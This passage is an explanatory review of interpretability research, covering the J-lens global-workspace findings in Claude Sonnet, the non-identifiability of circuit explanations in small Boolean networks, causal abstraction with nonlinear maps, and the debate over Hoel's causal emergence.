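The J-space behaves like a workspace only from about layer 38 to layer 92. In earlier layers, the lens gives mostly noise, which may mean that there is nothing to read or that the lens works badly so far from the output. In the workspace layers, the lens's top words stay the same over several tokens. In the last few layers, the lens switches to the next token.

At a typical position in the band, about 25 J-lens vectors are active at above-chance levels. To test how many separate ideas these represent, the researchers gave Sonnet lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words it had already read were present at any time, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list was present after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. Many active vectors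 can therefore represent a single category. When the list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

### More than a shared channel?

The residual stream already gives a transformer's components a shared channel. This alone cannot explain the results, because the stream also carries information the model does not use in its reports, such as the character count during line-breaking. The workspace hypothesis is the stronger claim that components favour some directions in the stream over others.

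Gurnee and colleagues tested this on the weights. They passed vectors of equal length through the next MLP and measured the size of its output. In the workspace layers, J-lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as large as random directions did, while the directions that single neurons write to produced outputs no larger than random ones. They also compared each neuron's weights with equal numbers of J-lens vectors and neuron directions. The best match was a J-lens vector for 60% to 65% of neurons in the workspace layers, compared with about 15% in earlier layers.

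Some of this advantage may come from how the lens vectors are selected. They are directions in which a change has a large average effect on the output. Such a change often acts through the next MLP, so the vectors will tend to match what that MLP responds to. But J-lens vectors selected in the same way had no advantage in the early layers. Sparse autoencoder features that aligned with a few J-lens vectors also produced larger outputs than other features did. The directions of these features come from a separate training procedure, although the researchers still used the lens to sort them.

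The researchers ablated the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that copied J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully from one position to another. This left 67% of the top 25 J-lens words unchanged at the worst-affected layers, compared with 86% when they ablated random heads from the same layers. The predicted next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. In another experiment, they added the vector for a concept such as lightning while the model read a message, then asked the model whether it had detected an implanted thought. It named the concept 54% of the time with all its heads and 9% of the time without the copying heads. Ablating random heads did not reduce the rate.

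### Comments from outside Anthropic

Anthropic invited several experts to respond in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the best-known neural version of global workspace theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, call the finding a landmark but urge caution about parallels with the human mind. They corresponded with the researchers while the paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is more like a review than a later assessment.

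Their main reservation concerned ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing way in which information enters the human workspace. The researchers then added an experiment that replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two,

(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

and raised α from 0 to 1. In early layers the activation moved gradually from one country to the other. From about layer 38 it stayed close to one of them and switched abruptly at some value of α. The whole activation did this, including the part outside the J-space, though the J-space part switched slightly more sharply and settled earlier. The experiment therefore supports a change at that depth without the lens, but the abrupt choice is not special to the J-space.

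Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 active concepts was a lot, since estimates for human working memory are usually three or four. The word lists partly address this concern. Competition between tasks was moderate. When Sonnet had to think about a concept and solve an arithmetic problem while copying a sentence, the answer reached the top of the J-lens in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when it had only the arithmetic to do.

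Human workspace activity lasts because signals circulate between brain regions, whereas a transformer's signals pass through each layer once per token. Global workspace theory also predicts neurons specialised for the workspace, but the J-space uses the same neurons as the model's other computations. Gurnee and colleagues accept that they have not shown the separate specialised processes that the theory describes, so the evidence is better for a shared format than for a complete workspace.

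Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. Gurnee and colleagues have published code and prompts for testing other models.

### Could separate circuits have revealed it?

A study of the circuit for the spider question would identify the vector for "spider", the components that write it, and those that use it to find the number of legs. It would not show that the vectors for "France" and "Spanish" behave in the same way, or that a small set of heads relays many such vectors. The global structure is a format that many circuits share, though each uses only a few of its vectors.

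Researchers could probably have assembled the finding from enough circuits, and the J-lens does something close to this. The matrix J averages derivatives from individual passages, and each attribution graph also rests on a linear approximation to a single run. Averaging makes the map less accurate on any one prompt but lets it apply to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues describe several earlier results as partial observations of the same structure, including the synergistic core and Wendler and colleagues' finding of English-like intermediate steps in models reading other languages. A collection of circuits lacks a common set of labels for comparing them. The lens supplies these labels by attaching each direction to a token. However, many concepts have no single-token name, and a list of active words does not show how they relate.

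The J-space cannot replace the circuits either. Gurnee and colleagues built an attribution graph from J-lens vectors for Sonnet's answer to (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which is 49. The graph contained 21, 42 and "doubled", and replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. But most of the influence on the output came from outside the J-space. Replacing the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to have done the first addition elsewhere and put only the result, 21, into the J-space. Explaining how it got 21 would require a circuit that the J-lens does not reveal, and the researchers have not yet identified the mechanism that brings such results into the J-space.

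## Small Boolean networks, where many explanations fit

Gurnee and colleagues chose how to define the J-lens, and a different lens would have divided the same activations differently. Anyone who describes a whole network must make similar choices. Researchers can see how much the result depends on these choices by studying networks small enough for them to list and test every candidate explanation.

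In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks that compute simple logical functions. They asked whether the standard tests in mechanistic interpretability identify a single explanation of a network's behaviour. They borrowed the term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. Their main example computes exclusive-or and has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

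### Looking for the place first or the algorithm first

An explanation in their sense is an account of what algorithm the network runs and where each step happens. In the strategy they call where-then-what, researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then work out what its components compute. Wang and colleagues studied indirect objects in roughly this way. In what-then-where, researchers first propose an algorithm, then search the activations for its intermediate values.

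For the first strategy, Méloux and colleagues tried every way of deleting neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still computed exclusive-or perfectly. They then tried to read each remaining neuron as a logic gate by choosing a cutoff and counting activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if the cutoff is between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if the cutoff is between 1 and 2. A reading of the whole circuit passes if its gates fit the activations of every neuron. The circuits had an average of 535.8 passing readings, or 45,543 in total.

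For the second strategy, the researchers tested two algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both algorithms passed, and the researchers found 159 ways of locating them in the network. They had listed 56 formulas for exclusive-or that a network of this depth could carry out, and they tested only these two.

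The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. With two neurons per hidden layer, the median was 38 under the first strategy and 8 under the second. With five, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. The medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing, but those for the first strategy are still underestimates, because the researchers only tested circuits that omitted more than 30% of the components.

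Spare capacity seems to be part of the cause. When the researchers trained a network of fixed size on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. But in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network must have either no valid circuit or at least that many.

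### How much the explanations disagree

These totals exaggerate the disagreement. For another exclusive-or network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit, and two of them differ only at the output neuron. In one reading, this neuron outputs 1 whenever the first of its two inputs is 0. In the other, it does so only if the second input is also 1. The two rules disagree only when both inputs are 0, and no input to the network produces that combination. Two of the four algorithms that passed for the same network are

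not (A and B), and (A or B)

not [(A and B), or not (A or B)]

These are equivalent by an elementary rule of logic. They also use the same distinctions in the same neurons, with the labels 0 and 1 swapped.

Other disagreements are real, such as the one between the two algorithms tested on the first network. One needs an intermediate value that distinguishes the input (1, 0) from (0, 1), and the other does not, so they differ on whether the network makes that distinction while computing its output.

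Stricter tests can eliminate some of these explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a system in which two nodes, A and B, each copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Three circuits reproduce this behaviour: A alone, B alone, and both together. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B and rejects the circuit with both, which is the complete one. If someone sets X to 1 and forces A to 0, the system still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit with only A outputs 0. Forcing B to 0 instead eliminates the circuit with only B in the same way, so only the circuit with both nodes passes. Wang and colleagues' completeness test is similar. It compares a circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from each.

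Researchers have started to measure the problem in language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less so when it was high. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a study in which the circuits found by one automated method changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way, and concluded that circuit-level evidence does not hold up when those choices change.

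### Causal abstraction and the map that does the work

The algorithm-first strategy depends on causal abstraction, which adds interventions to the commuting condition for coarse-graining. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher proposes that it first computes S = a + b and then S + c. To test this, the researcher chooses a base input, say (1, 2, 3), and a source input, say (4, 5, 7). In the algorithm, replacing the base's value of S (3) with the source's (9) changes the answer from 6 to 12. In the network, the researcher copies the activations that supposedly hold S from the source run into the base run and lets the later layers continue. If the network also outputs 12, it agrees with the algorithm on this pair of inputs. The share of pairs on which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. If they agree under every allowed intervention, the algorithm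 is a causal abstraction of the network.

The network may not have separate neurons for the value of S, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They exchange the coordinates assigned to S and then reverse the map. The simplest map leaves the neurons as they are. A linear map, such as a rotation, can represent S as a direction in activation space, while a nonlinear map can represent it as a curve or a more complicated shape.

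Even a rotation can make two different algorithms fit. Suppose one layer of the network stores a, b and c in three neurons, and the next layer adds all three in one step. We can rotate the first layer's coordinates so that one coordinate is proportional to a + b. Replacing that coordinate's value with the source's turns (1, 2, 3) into (4, 5, 3), and the network outputs 12, which is what an algorithm that first computes a + b predicts. A different rotation makes one coordinate proportional to b + c. Replacing that coordinate's value turns (1, 2, 3) into (1, 5.5, 6.5), and the network outputs 13, which is what an algorithm that first computes b + c predicts. Both algorithms score 100%, although the network never computes either sum as a separate step.

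With no limit on the map, the test becomes uninformative. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that meets five conditions. It must be possible to list the inputs one after another, as with strings of text. Every layer must give different inputs different activations, and must have some activations that lead to each possible output. The network must also solve the task and have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Sutter and colleagues argue that language models meet these conditions at least approximately, though some may be unable to produce certain outputs.

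The second and third conditions allow the map to perform the algorithm's computation itself. If every input has its own activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input from them and output the value the algorithm would have computed. After the exchange, the reverse map can produce activations that lead to the required answer. The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data.

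Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be learned in practice, using the indirect object task and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose the answer. They trained small reversible neural networks to serve as nonlinear maps. These maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on models of every size, even when the models were untrained and their weights were random. The theorem does not cover the untrained models, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

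In the largest model, the most complex map tested scored nearly perfectly from the start of training, even though the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance and approached a perfect score only at the end of training.

A second task asked whether two pairs of vectors matched, meaning that the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the algorithms that first compare the vectors within a pair fitted worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept the results of those comparisons. With nonlinear maps, this difference between layers disappeared. One algorithm, which copies the first vector before computing the answer, stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, so in practice the maps did not fit every algorithm. The researchers suspect that their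 maps were not powerful enough for this one.

### Restricting the map

Sutter and colleagues suggest restricting the maps to linear ones when there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, which are small models trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. They tried limiting how much a probe could memorise, measuring accuracy against complexity, and preferring probes with short descriptions, but never agreed on a solution.

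*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that researchers disagree about whether linear maps are too permissive or too restrictive. Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can store it in a clearly nonlinear form. But the paper reports no known case of a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. If that is still true, requiring linear maps might lose little.

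Testing the map on new cases is a more useful restriction. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map failed on the new names, apparently because it had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to read their order. Another good check is to run the same procedure on an untrained network, because we learn little about what training produced from a map that works equally well there.

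These restrictions can keep the test from being trivial, but they do not guarantee a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues looked for intermediate values in sets of whole neurons, without rotating the activations, and still found 159 locations for two algorithms. In the example of the three stored numbers, both rotations would work on any new numbers.

### Effective information

If several descriptions pass, researchers might prefer the one that captures the most causal influence. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), argues that this can be a description of the whole. He uses a quantity called effective information. To calculate it, one sets a system to each of its possible states with equal probability and measures how much its current state then reveals about its next:

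EI = H(next state) − average H(next state, given the current one)

where H is uncertainty in bits.

Suppose a system has four states. From any of the first three, it moves to one of those three with probability ⅓ each (so it may stay where it is). If it is in the fourth state, it stays there. When all four starting states are equally likely, so are all four next states, which gives an uncertainty of 2 bits. Knowing that the system started in one of the first three reduces this to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and knowing that it started in the fourth reduces it to zero. The effective information is therefore 2 − ¾ × 1.58 = 0.81 bits.

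We can group the first three states into one state, A, and call the fourth B. The system then stays in whichever of the two it starts in. If A and B are equally likely at the start, knowing the current state removes all uncertainty about the next, so the effective information is 1 bit. Hoel calls such an increase causal emergence and concludes that a macro description can have more causal power than the complete micro description.

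He explains the gain by comparing macro descriptions to error-correcting codes. If a sender uses each of the system's four states as a separate message, communication often fails because noise mixes up the first three, but it never fails if the sender uses only two messages, A and B. A good macro description groups states that noise would confuse anyway, just as a code avoids signals the receiver could not tell apart.

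In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the increase comes from changing the starting probabilities between the two calculations. If the four detailed states are equally likely, A has probability ¾ and B has probability ¼. If A and B are equally likely, the first three states each have probability ⅙ and the fourth has probability ½. The table gives the information for both levels under both assumptions.

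| Starting probabilities | Four detailed states | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Each detailed state ¼ | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Each group ½ | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the top left of the table with the bottom right. With the same starting probabilities at both levels, the difference disappears. Aaronson makes the same point with an eight-state system in which the first seven states all lead to the first and the eighth leads to itself. Hoel's method gives this system 0.54 bits at the micro level and 1 bit when the states are grouped. In general, if the starting probabilities at the two levels are compatible, the macro description cannot predict more than the micro one, because the micro state determines the group.

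Hoel had anticipated part of this objection, writing that an experimenter's choice of interventions reveals a causal structure that already exists, and that nature may also act on some systems in ways that make the macro states equally likely. Aaronson answered that unknown interventions could produce many other distributions too, and he did not change his mind after Hoel sent a five-page response. In *a primer on causal emergence*, Hoel wrote that the criticism seemed to reflect a misunderstanding of the theory.

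The analogy with codes correctly implies that the system can carry at most 1 bit reliably from one step to the next. But the second row of the table shows that this is equally true of the detailed description if the sender uses the detailed states with the right probabilities. Grouping the states makes the best strategy easy to find and shortens the description without losing information about which group comes next. These are good reasons to use the macro description, but they don't mean it has causal power that the detailed one lacks.

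In *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee (2022) raise a different problem. Interventions on Hoel's macro-variables can be ambiguous, because setting the system to A could mean setting it to any of three detailed states. This is harmless in the four-state example, where all three have the same effects. But suppose the third state always led to the fourth. The result of setting the system to A would then depend on which detailed state the experimenter chose, and an average over the three would not describe any one of these interventions. Eberhardt and Lee also show that marginalisation, which removes a variable from a causal model while keeping its indirect effects, can give a different result when done before abstraction than when done after it. They argue that a good account of causes at several scales should avoid both problems.

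Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, point out that Hoel's theory needs a coarse-graining that is either chosen in advance or found by maximising effective information, and that this maximisation is hard for large systems. Synergy-based criteria do not, in principle, need a coarse-graining chosen in advance. Yuan and colleagues defend Hoel's approach by citing a comparison in which Comolatti and Hoel found causal emergence under several measures of causal strength and concluded that it does not depend on the choice of measure. This does not answer Aaronson's objection if the comparisons still use different starting probabilities for the two levels.

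Hoel has since revised the theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025). He now divides a system's causal workings among all the scales that contribute to them, instead of tying the system to one best scale, and calls a system more complex if those workings are spread more widely across scales. He also bases the calculation on a notion of causation that he says is robust to different background assumptions. The revision fits better with the idea that several descriptions of one network can be useful together, but researchers who use it still have to defend how it divides causation among descriptions of the same events.

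### More than one level of mechanism

Philosophers who study mechanisms have long accepted that one system can have several good explanations. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply this view to neural networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. A neuroscientist may treat a neuron's firing as a basic step in one explanation and explain it in another by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both explanations describe mechanisms, and neither is more real than the other. Williams and colleagues therefore reject the search for one true way of dividing a network into parts. They want researchers to judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a particular purpose. This position is called explanatory pluralism. Like Kästner and Crook, they count higher-level structures as mechanisms, so they reject Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge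 that the field is reductionist.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) come closer to the view that Williams and colleagues reject. They argue that a network contains a unique ideal explanation of its own behaviour, given by its computations and learned representations. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations, layer by layer. This standard would exclude many circuits that only reproduce the output, but it would not always single out one description of a step. In the circuit with 24 readings, the two rules for the output neuron give the same result for every input, so they match its activations equally well.

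Pluralism does not remove the problem that Méloux and colleagues found. They looked for conflicting explanations that answer the same question in the same way. Descriptions of ion channels and of neurons can both be true, but the claims that a network first computes a + b and that it first computes b + c conflict if each describes the network's only intermediate step. Méloux and colleagues accept that either explanation could serve someone who only wants to predict or control a network. The conflict matters more to someone who wants to know how the network works.

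### Are descriptions of the whole worse off?

People who describe the whole network have more freedom than people who look for circuits. A circuit analyst chooses a set of components, a kind of ablation and a score, but the architecture determines which components there are to choose from. Someone who proposes a macro-variable also chooses how to compute it from the activations, and Sutter and colleagues' experiments show how misleading the result can be when that choice is unrestricted. A macro-variable that needs an elaborate map from the activations deserves more suspicion than one that uses a few directions, such as the six dimensions in which Haiku represents its character count.

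Descriptions of the whole network can be more stable in other ways. Hu and colleagues cite studies of language models in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training, tasks and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. *Explanation Multiplicity* describes a study by Bayat Makou and colleagues, who kept the task fixed, varied the statistics of the input, and found structurally different circuits that implemented the same computation. In such cases the circuit is the less certain part of the explanation. The description of the algorithm is more stable partly because it is less detailed, so it can be wrong in fewer ways than a list of attention heads.

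Once an analyst has chosen a map and an algorithm, the network still determines whether they agree. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* shows something similar with ordinary graphs. It reduces two graphs from 450 nodes to nine communities and compares three measures of how closely connected they are before and after. All three measures improve in one graph and get worse in the other. The analyst chose the reduction and the measures, but the difference in results comes from the graphs.

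When two simple descriptions of a network both pass, the information it discards can sometimes show which is better. In the example of the three numbers, the layer that stores a, b and c supports both algorithms. If a later layer kept only a + b and c, nobody could recover b + c from it, so the account that starts with a + b would be better. Such clear evidence is rare in language models. Their layers seem to keep nearly all the information about the input, as the second condition of Sutter and colleagues' theorem requires, and this would include whatever a rival explanation needs.
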